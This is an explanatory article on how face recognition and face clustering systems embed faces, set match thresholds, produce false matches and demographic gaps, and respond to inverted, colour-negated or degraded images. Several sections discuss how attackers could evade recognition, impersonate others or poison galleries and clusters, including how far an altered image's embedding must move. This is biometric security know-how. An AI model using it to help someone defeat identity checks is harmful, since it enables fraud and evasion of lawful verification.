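# How altered images mislead face recognition and face clustering

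## How does a face recognition system compare and group photographs?

Face recognition matches people by comparing images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, border kiosks use it to check travellers against their passports, police use it to search mugshots and driving-licence photographs, and photo apps use it to group pictures of the same person. These systems work in much the same way: a neural network converts each face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and software treats two faces as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a set threshold.

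The system's decision depends on the positions of the embeddings, so anything that moves an embedding can change the decision. Examples include turning a picture upside down, blurring it heavily, or altering its pixels in a faint pattern that no viewer would notice. A synthetic face also has an embedding, which may be close to a real person's. Sometimes only the altered image is affected, but errors can spread if the system groups other photographs with that image, stores it as the reference for a named person, or trains a network on it.

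### From photograph to embedding

Given a street photograph of about two million pixel values, the system first uses a face detector to draw a box around each face it finds. The detector is now usually a neural network, such as RetinaFace. The system doesn't compare or group any face that the detector misses.

The software next aligns the face. It marks five landmarks (the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), then rotates, scales and shifts the image until these points fall as nearly as possible on a fixed template. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026) uses such a template to study how small an image file can get before the face in it stops matching. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) tested Google's system on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749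 people. With a fixed central crop, 98.87% of the system's same-or-different decisions were right. Using a face detector to align the images first raised this to 99.63% and cut errors by about two thirds.

An alignment error can also affect the whole face. *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* (2024) compares RetinaFace's landmarks with ones that human annotators placed, and shows that one or two misplaced points can change the scale and position of the entire crop. The recognition network then receives every pixel in the wrong place, even if most of the landmarks were correct. Mismatched preprocessing also causes most failures to reproduce published accuracy figures, according to InsightFace's *Choosing a Face Recognition Model*, a guide from the makers of an open-source toolkit.

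Some systems then reduce differences in pose or lighting, for example by generating a frontal view of a turned head (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*). The crop, commonly 112 by 112 pixels, goes into the recognition network, which outputs the embedding, a list of 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in many later systems. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes a reduction from two million pixel values to five landmarks, 12,544 pixels, 512 numbers and finally one similarity score. The original scene has roughly 4,000 times as many values as the embedding. Training determines what the 512 numbers encode, and none of them has an assigned meaning such as "width of the nose".

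### How training arranges the embeddings

A network with random starting values scatters photographs of the same person across the embedding space. Training on millions of photographs labeled by identity moves each person's photographs closer together and different people's photographs farther apart. How it moves them depends on the loss function, a penalty that training is meant to lower.

FaceNet's triplet loss works on three images at once: an anchor, a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of somebody else). The squared distance from anchor to positive, plus a margin of 0.2, should be smaller than the squared distance from anchor to negative. The penalty is whatever is lacking:

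max(0, d²(anchor, positive) − d²(anchor, negative) + 0.2)

Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 and the negative at 0.6. The penalty is 0.1, and training adjusts the network to bring the positive closer and move the negative further away. If the negative were at 0.9, the penalty would be zero and the triplet would not change the network. Many triplets have zero penalty, so Schroff and colleagues searched batches of around 1,800 faces for negatives that were further away than the positive but still inside the margin. Always choosing the closest negatives could make the network collapse early in training and give the same output for every face. The training set contained 100 to 200 million face crops of about eight million people.

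*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents an angular-margin method that does not use triplets. Training keeps one reference direction, called a centre, for each person in the training set, and the network learns to classify each photograph as one of these people. The smaller the angle between the photograph's embedding and a person's centre, the higher that person's score. Before scoring the correct person, the loss makes the task harder by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle. Suppose an embedding lies 40 degrees from the correct person's centre and 60 degrees from someone else's. Plain classification would already count it as correct, but with the added angle it is scored as if it were 69 degrees from the correct centre. The other person therefore scores higher, and training has to move the embedding closer to the correct centre. After training, the system keeps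 only the part of the network that produces embeddings, which it can apply to people who were not in the training set.

Both methods scale every embedding to length one, so the embeddings all lie on a sphere in 128 or 512 dimensions and differ only in direction. Apple trains the network behind its Photos app in much the same way as ArcFace.

### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, found by subtracting them number by number, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, found by multiplying them number by number, adding the products and dividing the sum by both embeddings' lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Many papers report one minus this value and call it cosine distance.

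For embeddings a and b of length one, either measure gives the other:

d² = |a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a·b) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ

d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

For an ArcFace network on LFW, Deng and colleagues measured the angle between each person's average embedding and that of the nearest other person. The mean was 66.55 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.398, which gives a straight-line distance of √(2 − 0.796), or 1.10, a squared distance (the measure FaceNet uses) of 1.20, and a cosine distance of 0.60. A "threshold of 0.6" is therefore useless unless the reader knows which measure it refers to. Single photographs lay much nearer to their own person's average, at 28.05 degrees, a straight-line distance of 0.48.

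The conversion also makes published results comparable. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports average Euclidean distances on LFW of 0.670 within a person and 1.376 between people for FaceNet. For one ArcFace network, it gives cosine distances of 0.290 and 0.996, which convert to Euclidean distances of roughly 0.76 and 1.41, close to FaceNet's. As written, the paper's formula for the within-person average includes each image's zero distance to itself, so the real spread is somewhat wider. A cosine distance of 0.996 means that the embeddings of two people picked at random are, on average, almost at a right angle. A matcher is therefore unlikely to confuse someone with an average stranger, and false matches come from the strangers whose embeddings are nearest.

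An embedding holds more than identity. Leroy and colleagues took photographs of 1,965 celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, such as sex or smiling, and found that most of the attributes affected the distances between different people, although the training labels had contained only identity. Men's and women's faces fell into visibly separate regions. Image properties such as contrast also affected the embeddings, which suggests that altering these properties could shift an embedding without changing anything a viewer would call identity.

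### Verification, identification and clustering

Verification compares one image with one other, for example to check whether the person holding a phone is its owner. The image being tested is called the probe. The system computes one score, compares it with the threshold, and accepts or refuses the probe.

In identification, the system compares the probe with a gallery of named reference images or embeddings to find who, if anyone, the person is. A gallery may hold several images of each person, which *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) recommends when someone's photographs vary widely. The simplest method is to run a verification against every entry and sort the scores, though *FRTE Demographics*, a page of test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that some algorithms search differently. With the simple method, false matches quickly become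 more likely as the gallery grows. If one comparison in 10,000 between strangers is wrongly accepted and the errors are independent, a stranger searched against 10,000 people has a 63% chance of matching at least one of them.

In clustering, the system receives photographs without names and has to group them so that each group holds one person. A thousand photographs make 499,500 pairs, and if nearly all of those pairs show different people, the same error rate would produce about 50 false links. A false link can also do more harm in clustering than in the other tasks, because it may join two whole groups.

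One product often combines these tasks. Apple describes how Photos detects faces and upper bodies, computes an embedding for each, and clusters the embeddings, typically overnight while the device charges. The first pass joins only very close matches, and these joins are permanent. A later pass merges the small clusters into larger ones. The app builds its gallery of known people from the clusters, mostly the largest, and compares each new photograph with that gallery. An unlabelled photograph can therefore affect how the app identifies people in later ones.

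### False matches and false non-matches

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. To measure them, a tester runs many comparisons with known answers, separates the same-person scores from the different-person scores, and counts the errors in each set at a given threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, or at best leaves it unchanged. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* gives the example of a phone that accepts one stranger in 10,000 and rejects its owner once in 100,000 attempts. Identification has its own versions of the two rates, which depend on both the threshold and the size of the gallery.

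False non-matches and false matches tend to have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, such as poor lighting or a badly tilted camera. False matches come mainly from real likeness between faces and occur even in pristine photographs. Their rate also varies by age, sex and region of birth at the same threshold. Artefacts such as reflections or spectacles can in principle cause false matches too, but these are specific to the algorithm. This evidence suggests that careless damage to a photograph would mostly stop it from matching other photographs of the same person. Making it match a chosen stranger would probably take more luck or a deliberate method.

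### Where an altered image can enter

The most studied attack changes only the probe. Someone alters the picture, or wears something that changes how they appear in it, either to avoid recognition or to pass as another person. Kilany and Mahfouz call these aims obfuscation and impersonation. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) classifies changes to a trained model's input as evasion. The attack doesn't change the gallery or the network, so later probes are unaffected.

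A poisoning attack puts the altered image into data that the system will keep using. NIST uses the term "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. The same reasoning about tampered data applies wherever stored images affect later decisions.

An attacker can poison face clustering just by adding images to a collection before the system groups it. The attacker does not have to label the images, because the system forms groups without labels. Such attacks are also known outside face recognition. For example, NIST cites the poisoning of clustering used to sort malware.

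The gallery is a second target, where the name attached to an image matters as much as its pixels. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, reports that the company Clearview built its gallery from over three billion images taken from public sources online, so anyone who posts a photograph may be supplying references. The survey also reports that operators sometimes add probes to the gallery. US border authorities do this with photographs of foreign travellers. In such a system, an altered probe can remain in the gallery and be used in later comparisons.

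In Deng and colleagues' tests on MegaFace, a benchmark with a million gallery images, accidental errors in the data hurt identification far more than verification. Their network first put the right person at the top in 81.03% of searches. After they found many wrong labels and cleaned both the probes and the gallery, the same network reached 98.35%. Its verification score, at a false match rate of one in a million, rose only from 96.98% to 98.48%.

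Poisoned training data has the broadest effect, because it changes the network that computes every embedding. The victim may be unable to inspect that data. Wenger and colleagues note that many companies and agencies buy or license a trained network instead of training their own. A backdoor is a hidden rule that the network learns from poisoned images. To use one, an attacker usually has to add images containing a visual trigger to the training set and later show the trigger to the finished system.

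### What the attacker knows

In the white-box case, an attacker has full knowledge of the network and can calculate how a change to each pixel would move the embedding. Few outsiders know a commercial product's network this well, but Deng and colleagues published their trained models, and a product built on a public network is much less secret. NIST regards white-box tests chiefly as a way to measure the worst case.

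Other attackers can only submit images and read the system's output, which may be a score or just "match" or "no match", so they have to find a useful alteration by trial and error. An attacker who can't see even the output can prepare the image on a surrogate model, a network they can inspect, and hope that the alteration also works on the hidden one. NIST calls both situations black-box and uses grey-box for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's design but not its trained values.

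Knowing the network also doesn't give a person control over the data. Someone may have an exact copy of the model but be able to add only three photographs to an album, without knowing what else is in it. For clustering, this limited access to the album can matter more than limited knowledge of the model, since the groups depend on all the other images.

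## How is the match threshold set, and what values are typical?

A face recognition system needs a threshold to turn a distance into a decision, and the network does not supply one. The system's owner sets it to implement a policy, as Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*. An airport worried about impostors might accept one false match in a million and send more genuine travellers to a staffed desk. A photo app can allow more false matches, since occasionally mixing up two cousins does little harm. In both cases the owner picks a tolerable error rate, and a tester then finds the threshold that produces it.

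### Calibrating a threshold

The tester runs photographs of known people through the whole pipeline, with the same face detector and alignment as the live system, then computes the similarity of many different-person pairs and many same-person pairs. Suppose the target FMR is 1 in 100,000, the example InsightFace uses, and the tester has a million different-person pairs. Ten of them may match at that rate, so the tester sets the threshold at about the tenth-highest similarity among those pairs. The FNMR is the share of same-person pairs that fall below that threshold. The tester then keeps that threshold and measures both rates again on new photographs.

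The second measurement matters because only a few pairs determined the first. The ten most similar pairs labeled as different people may include twins, siblings, or one person filed under two names. Grother gives these as the causes of the high different-person scores in NIST's search test on 12 million mugshots. A threshold based on such pairs fits the collection it came from better than it will fit the next one.

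InsightFace's rule of thumb for the number of different-person pairs is ten divided by the target FMR. That makes 100,000 pairs for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and ten million for one in a million. A system operating at the target rate should then produce about ten false matches, which is enough for a rough estimate. If exactly ten turn up, the true rate probably lies between half and nearly twice the measured one. Even if a test of n independent pairs finds no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence).

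About 4,500 photographs of different people are enough to form ten million pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because each photograph appears in thousands of them and one unusual face can cause many false matches. The same is true of the largest tests. For one study, NIST made 195 billion comparisons by comparing every image in a set of 442,019 with every image in another set of 441,517, but the images showed only 696,288 people.

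A very small test can produce a misleading threshold. In *Analysis of the Influence of Cosine Distance Threshold Values*, Holikov, Donets and colleagues recommend a cosine distance of 0.05 to 0.07 for an ArcFace model, after a test on LFW photographs with no false matches at any threshold. Their error rates move in steps of 1 in 38, which suggests 38 same-person pairs. The accuracy figures may not include any different-person pairs, because at every threshold they equal the share of same-person pairs accepted, and correctly rejected different-person pairs would have raised them. Holikov and colleagues do warn that their perfect scores probably reflect the sample. Leroy and colleagues measured an average cosine distance of 0.290 between LFW photographs of the same person with their ArcFace network, so a threshold of 0.07 would probably reject most genuine pairs there.

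### Typical values

For FaceNet, Schroff and colleagues found a best threshold of 1.242 on nine of the ten parts of the LFW test. FaceNet uses squared distance, so the Euclidean threshold is its square root, 1.11. The test has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so by the rule of ten it can support a false match rate of about 1 in 300, but not much lower.

OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library, includes a face network called SFace. A thread on the library's forum, *Face recognition*, quotes two thresholds for it: a cosine similarity of at least 0.363, or a Euclidean distance of at most 1.128. These are the same cut, as the conversion for embeddings of length one shows:

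d = √(2 − 2 × 0.363) = √1.274 ≈ 1.1287

The open-source library dlib uses a Euclidean distance threshold of 0.6. It doesn't scale its embeddings to length one, so this formula cannot convert its threshold. InsightFace gives a typical cosine similarity threshold of 0.30 to 0.45 for its open-source models, at false match rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Clustering has its own thresholds. PhotoPrism's *Face Recognition*, the documentation of an open-source photo manager, lists a clustering distance for each of five networks as of October 2026. PhotoPrism scales all embeddings to length one, and the values only make sense as Euclidean distances. If the largest, 1.07, were a cosine distance, it would allow an angle of more than 90 degrees between two embeddings, and the app would group the faces of random strangers.

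| Network and task | Published threshold | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, verification on LFW | 1.242 (squared distance) | 1.11 | 0.379 | 68° |
| SFace, verification in OpenCV | 0.363 (cosine similarity) | 1.13 | 0.363 | 69° |
| InsightFace models, verification | 0.30 to 0.45 (cosine similarity) | 1.18 to 1.05 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 73° to 63° |
| facenet, clustering | 0.64 (Euclidean) | 0.64 | 0.795 | 37° |
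| sface, clustering | 0.72 (Euclidean) | 0.72 | 0.741 | 42° |
| auraface, clustering | 0.98 (Euclidean) | 0.98 | 0.520 | 59° |
| arcface_mbf, clustering | 1.03 (Euclidean) | 1.03 | 0.470 | 62° |
| arcface_r50, clustering | 1.07 (Euclidean) | 1.07 | 0.428 | 65° |

SFace is used with a distance threshold of 1.13 for comparing two photographs and 0.72 for forming groups. The stricter value makes sense for clustering, where a false link does more harm. Once a group exists, PhotoPrism applies a looser rule and lets a new face join if its distance is within the group's radius plus an offset, a total that can reach 0.95 for SFace.

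### Why a threshold cannot move between models

PhotoPrism warns users against reusing a threshold from another model, because a distance that separates two people under one model merges them under another. Using the values in the table, someone who switched from arcface_r50 to facenet and kept the limit of 1.07 would let the app link faces up to 65 degrees apart, when the calibrated limit for facenet is 37 degrees. Using facenet's limit of 0.64 with arcface_r50 would leave many photographs of the same person unlinked. The thresholds differ because each network arranges faces differently, depending on its training images and how it crops faces. InsightFace advises recalculating the threshold even after further training of the same network. It treats the model, preprocessing and threshold as one unit, since a change in preprocessing can also shift the false match rate.

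Commercial products often replace the distance with a score on their own scale. Grother ran four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave a score of 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but it did not count as a match. About 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would score that high with the NEC algorithm.

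Some similarity scores look like percentages because they run from 0 to 100. Amazon's Rekognition service uses this scale in its face search for video streams, where the default threshold is 80 and the service raises any lower setting to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match, so a score of 80 doesn't mean the match has an 80% chance of being right. That chance also depends on how often the person is in the gallery, which can't be determined from the score for one pair of photographs.

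Innovatrics, a Slovak company, ties its scores to error rates with the formula score = −10 × log₁₀(false accept rate). A score of 40 corresponds to a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, and 60 to 1 in a million. The company says the formula is based on general data and that customers will get different rates on their own data. In NIST's tests, one Innovatrics algorithm had an FMR of 1 in 33,000 on mugshots at a threshold of 30.7, whereas the formula gives about 1 in 1,200. The version submitted to NIST may use another scale, or the mugshots may differ from the company's data, and a customer couldn't tell which from the threshold alone.

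### The effect of gallery size

A threshold that is strict enough for comparing two photographs may be far too loose for searching a large gallery. If a search makes N independent comparisons, the chance that a person who is not in the gallery matches at least one entry is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST calls this the false positive identification rate. For small values, it is close to N times the FMR. In NIST's example, a casino has a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million, so each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would get about five false alarms daily. If one real cheat also came in each day, most alarms would still be false. Nearly all the people searched against a watchlist are not on it, so even a low rate can produce a steady flow of errors. When the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy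 chain Rite Aid in 2023, it reported that the chain's face recognition system had generated thousands of false matches.

At the same FMR, a gallery of 10,000 gives a false match in 1% of such searches and one of 100,000 in almost 10%. The FBI mugshot set that NIST used for its 2019 study held 1.6 million images, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). For a gallery of that size:

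1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,600,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.80

About 80% of searches for a person who is not in the database would return at least one false match. Reducing this to 1% would require an FMR of about 1 in 160 million. By the rule of ten, testing that rate directly would take 1.6 billion different-person pairs.

The 80% figure assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because all 1.6 million use the same probe. A face that resembles many others may match dozens of entries, while a more distinctive face may match none. Suppose that 10% of people have an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and the rest have an FMR of practically zero. The average FMR is still one in a million, and the average search still produces 1.6 false matches. But searches for those 10% of people produce about 16 false matches each, and only 10% of all searches return any. Real galleries presumably lie between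 these two cases.

NIST describes some systems that adjust each score using the other scores from the gallery, and others that build an index and compare the probe with only part of it. With some of these, the share of searches that return a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An operator has to test such a system as a whole, because its results for single pairs don't predict its results for searches.

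### Error rates at a fixed false match rate

Because every algorithm has its own score scale, NIST compares algorithms by setting each one's threshold to give the same FMR and then measuring the FNMR. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) ranked algorithms at an FMR of one in a million on visa photographs and one in 100,000 on mugshots taken many years apart.

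By March 2026 the test covered more than 350 algorithms. On pairs of border-crossing photographs, at an FMR of one in a million, the algorithm ranked 112th rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The developers of the most accurate algorithms included QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics.

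With algorithms this accurate, an operator can set a strict threshold and lose few genuine matches if the photographs are reasonable. According to Grother, the remaining false rejections come mainly from very poor images, many years of ageing, children's faces and injuries. Grother also warns that organisations may still be running much older algorithms. Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID on its phones, but says the chance of a false match is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

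### One threshold, different groups

An FMR of one in a million is an average over the people in the test. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In general, false matches were more common among women, among African and East Asian people, and among the old and the very young. Some algorithms, including several developed in Asia, didn't follow this pattern.

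NIST's results for the Innovatrics algorithm mentioned above show the size of the effect. The threshold stayed at 30.7 throughout, and all the photographs were good frontal portraits. Among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 pair in 16,000 matched falsely. The rate was about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, which is over 200 times the Polish men's rate. Even the Polish men's rate was twice the nominal 1 in 33,000. This may be because the two people in each pair shared a sex, an age group and a country of birth, and such people tend to look more alike than a random pair.

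Searches show similar gaps, but the make-up of the gallery also affects them. One NIST test used a gallery of about 350,000 people from four world regions and searched for people who were not in it. With one algorithm, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women returned another East Asian woman, while about 1 in 1,300 searches for Eastern European men returned another Eastern European man, a difference of about 80 times. Part of this difference arose because the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 Eastern European men, which gave the women about 5.5 times as many chances to match. After adjusting for this, the false match rate per comparison was still roughly 15 times higher for the women.

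NIST summarises such gaps in one number by dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes this as the leading measure in a NIST draft from 2022, and an international standard has since made it mandatory. If a test had just two groups, with rates of 1 in 72 and 1 in 16,000, the geometric mean would be 1 in 1,073 and the result would be about 15. An algorithm with equal rates for all groups would score 1.

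According to NIST, these differences arise when an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's, for example because the training images included too few people from that group. NIST recommends choosing a threshold that keeps the FMR acceptable for the worst-affected group, but everyone else then faces a stricter threshold than necessary and more false rejections. A separate threshold for each group would avoid this, but a system usually can't reliably determine which group the person in a probe belongs to. Holikov and colleagues cite research that stores a separate threshold for each enrolled face and improves accuracy by up to 22% on one version of the LFW test.

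### Searches without a threshold

Police searches have historically used no threshold. The system returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, and an investigator looked through them. If the person was in the gallery and the probe was of decent quality and not too old, the right face was usually on the list. Searches for people who were not in the gallery still returned a full list of wrong faces, which makes the false positive identification rate 100% by NIST's definition.

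A low threshold can be reasonable when a trained person checks every candidate against other evidence, since a strict one might drop the right face from a blurred image. That person is then solely responsible for rejecting false matches. A higher threshold would return fewer innocent people but also miss more suspects, so the choice depends partly on how much review the police can do. NIST notes that operators sometimes set thresholds to limit how many candidates reach the reviewers.

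### What a looser or stricter threshold gives an attacker

A looser threshold makes it easier to pass as another person. Suppose the attacker's embedding is at a right angle to the target's, as a random stranger's is on average. To match under OpenCV's 69-degree threshold for SFace, the attacker has to alter the photograph enough to turn its embedding about 21 degrees toward the target's. PhotoPrism's clustering threshold for the same network is 42 degrees, which requires a turn of about 48 degrees.

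Tightening the threshold to keep out impostors makes it easier for someone to avoid a match. If their new photograph would normally lie 40 degrees from the stored one, they need to move it another 29 degrees under the looser threshold but only about 2 under the stricter one. In a search without a threshold, they have to make enough other faces in the gallery score higher than their own.

An impostor may also choose the target, in which case the false match rate for an average stranger understates the chance of a match. At a rate of 1 in 72, an impostor who could choose from 72 people in the same group would match one of them on average, without altering anything. A larger gallery offers more such candidates, and an impostor who does alter an image can start with the person who is already the closest match.

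The measured rates hold only for the kind of image the tester used. Grother shows a 32 by 24 pixel face image that gets a high similarity score with a picture of a different person, and reports that false matches at a fixed threshold also rise as the head turns away from the camera. For images far outside the calibration set, the operator may not know the false match rate.

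## What happens when a face image is upside down, colour-inverted or badly degraded?

Operators usually calibrate thresholds on upright, reasonably clear photographs. Anyone with a basic photo editor can make a picture unlike these by turning it upside down, inverting its colours or blurring it heavily, with no calculation or knowledge of the network. The result depends partly on the preprocessing steps, which may undo the alteration or pass it on to the network.

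### An upside-down face in the pipeline

A system must detect an upside-down face before it can recognise it. The older Viola-Jones detector finds only upright frontal faces and fails at a moderate tilt, according to *Image based Eye Gaze Tracking and its Applications* (2019). Neural detectors can also miss upside-down faces, because they are trained mainly on upright ones.

Some detectors are designed to handle rotated faces. *Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks* (Shi, Shan and colleagues, 2018) describes one made of three small networks. The first decides whether a possible face points up or down and turns the downward ones by 180 degrees, the second corrects quarter turns, and the third estimates the remaining angle. The first network got the direction right 95% of the time and the second 96%, while the third was off by 8 degrees on average.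 These figures don't show whether a recognition network could then identify the person.

Alignment can remove the inversion, because it rotates the face to fit the template. If the software finds the landmarks correctly on an inverted face, it rotates the face by about 180 degrees, and the network receives an ordinary upright crop.

The software also has to label the landmarks correctly. The person's right eye is on the left of an upright photograph but on the right of an upside-down one. A landmark finder trained only on upright faces might label whichever eye is on the left as the right eye. If alignment uses only the eyes, it applies no rotation and the crop stays upside down. If it uses five landmarks and only some of the labels are wrong, no rotation fits them all, and the face may end up at the wrong size or position.

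Bob, an open-source toolkit from the Idiap research institute in Switzerland, checks for swapped eye labels by comparing the left-to-right order of the labelled eyes with their order in the template. If the two differ, alignment would turn the image upside down, so the cropping function stops with an error by default. Mohammadi added the check in *Do not allow upside down faces in FaceCrop by default* to catch wrong annotations in databases. It also stops an inverted photograph with correct labels, which alignment would have turned upright. But an inverted photograph with swapped labels passes, because its eyes are in the expected order, and the network receives an upside-down face.

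Some systems don't align faces. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes detection as necessary and alignment as optional. Without alignment, any upside-down face that the detector finds stays upside down when it reaches the recognition network, unless the detector corrects the rotation.

### How networks embed inverted faces

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who use networks to study why people find inverted faces hard to recognise. Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues (2016), in *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry*, used a model first described in 2015, whose six layers are based on face-processing areas in the monkey brain. They trained it on 50 people, each photographed from 37 angles. In the layer that represents identity, the average Euclidean distance between different people was significantly smaller when their faces were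 inverted than when they were upright. The published version, *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches*, adds that this layer distinguished people only up to a rotation of about 25 degrees. The model is much smaller than a working recognition network, so this is only weak evidence about real systems.

In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Tian, Xie and colleagues found the same crowding in VGG-Face, a recognition network trained to identify 2,622 people. They tested it on 30 new people and, for comparison, 30 cups. For each person or cup, they averaged the network's responses to 50 upright photographs and to 50 inverted ones, then correlated the averages. The correlation is the cosine similarity between two lists of averaged responses after subtracting each list's mean.

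| Averages compared | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, both upright | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Different people, both inverted | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Upright faces and inverted faces | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Inverted faces and cups | 0.66 | 0.59 |

In the first of these layers, the averages for two people were about 74 degrees apart when upright and 33 degrees apart when inverted. Single photographs vary more than averages of 50 photographs, so two inverted images would probably be further apart. The gap almost disappeared in the final layer, which Tian and colleagues had retrained to classify the 60 faces and cups, but a recognition system would normally discard that layer. The retrained network classified 83% of the inverted faces as cups.

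That last figure measures categorisation, meaning whether a network classifies an image as a face or an object. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect of inversion. They retrained the last layer of each of five object-trained networks to separate faces from objects, and inversion lowered accuracy on faces by 5 to 8 percentage points. Their identity experiment did not include inverted faces.

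Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, directly tested how well networks recognise identity in upright and upside-down faces. They trained 1,224 networks on upright photographs, then compared 3,506 pairs of LFW faces by cosine distance in both orientations. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random same-person pair is closer together than a random different-person pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Inversion lowered accuracy by 0.018 for networks trained on roughly 100 images, 0.089 for roughly 1,000 and 0.18 for roughly 10,000. More training greatly improved recognition of upright faces but barely helped with inverted ones. Commercial networks train on millions of images, a range this experiment did not cover.

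In *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect* (Cottrell, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a standard network performed almost at chance on inverted pictures of familiar faces. Another network, which received images in a form that turns rotation into a simple shift, still recognised 50% of them. The orientation of the training images also matters. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), networks trained on inverted faces recognised inverted faces better than upright ones.

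Searching with an upside-down crop is therefore likely to miss upright photographs of the same person, and it may return upside-down crops of strangers. None of these studies reports how often either error occurs at a fixed threshold. VGG-Face is also an older network, and the embeddings of upside-down faces may be farther apart or closer together in a network trained with an angular margin.

### Colour negatives and mirror images

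A colour negative replaces each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 255, with 255 − v. Dark pupils turn white and shadows become highlights. The facial landmarks stay in place, so alignment cannot undo the change.

There is very little evidence on how recognition networks handle negatives. *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* deals with human viewers, who find some negative faces harder to recognise, and networks may respond differently. Leroy and colleagues found that contrast affects embeddings, so a negative's embedding probably differs somewhat from the original's. It might be close to those of other unusual images or just further from those of the person's normal photographs, but there seems to be no published measurement of either.

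A mirror image probably matters much less. Faces are nearly symmetrical, the mirrored face is still upright, and developers often add mirrored copies to the training images. There seem to be no direct tests of this either. Mirroring could still cause trouble if someone labels the eyes by hand, because in a mirrored selfie the person's right eye is on the right of the picture. Alignment can rotate an image but not mirror it, so it would turn this face upside down to put the eyes in the expected order. Bob's check would catch that mistake.

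### One cluster for all unrecognisable faces

Blur and low resolution remove detail, which affects older networks most. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) used the ranking of search results to predict whether the person in a probe image was in the gallery. This worked well for mugshot-quality probes with every network tested. At lower resolution, accuracy with FaceNet embeddings fell to 50%, no better than chance, while newer networks such as AdaFace lost less accuracy. Even so, *OODFace* (2024), a benchmark of common image corruptions, concludes that face recognition models remain vulnerable.

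*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) reports that badly degraded face images cluster together, although one might expect them to scatter or to land between the people they might show. The paper comes from an Amazon team separate from the developers of ArcFace.

Researchers took 10,000 faces from DeepGlint, a collection for training recognition networks, and corrupted 1,000 of them with a randomly chosen alteration: Gaussian blur, motion blur, reduced resolution, rotation, geometric distortion or covering part of the face. A network trained with an angular-margin loss computed the embeddings. The clustering method started with every image as its own group and repeatedly joined the closest groups. It produced one mixed cluster of unrecognisable faces, more than a hundred times larger than any other cluster.

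The size of the cluster is partly a result of the study's design. According to the preprint, corrupting 10% of the faces guaranteed a cluster larger than any one person's. If it held all 1,000 corrupted images, no other cluster can have had more than about ten. It is more surprising that the cluster combined different kinds of damage to photographs of different people, because damaged pictures of ordinary objects tend to group by type of damage, with blurred images in one cluster and dark ones in another.

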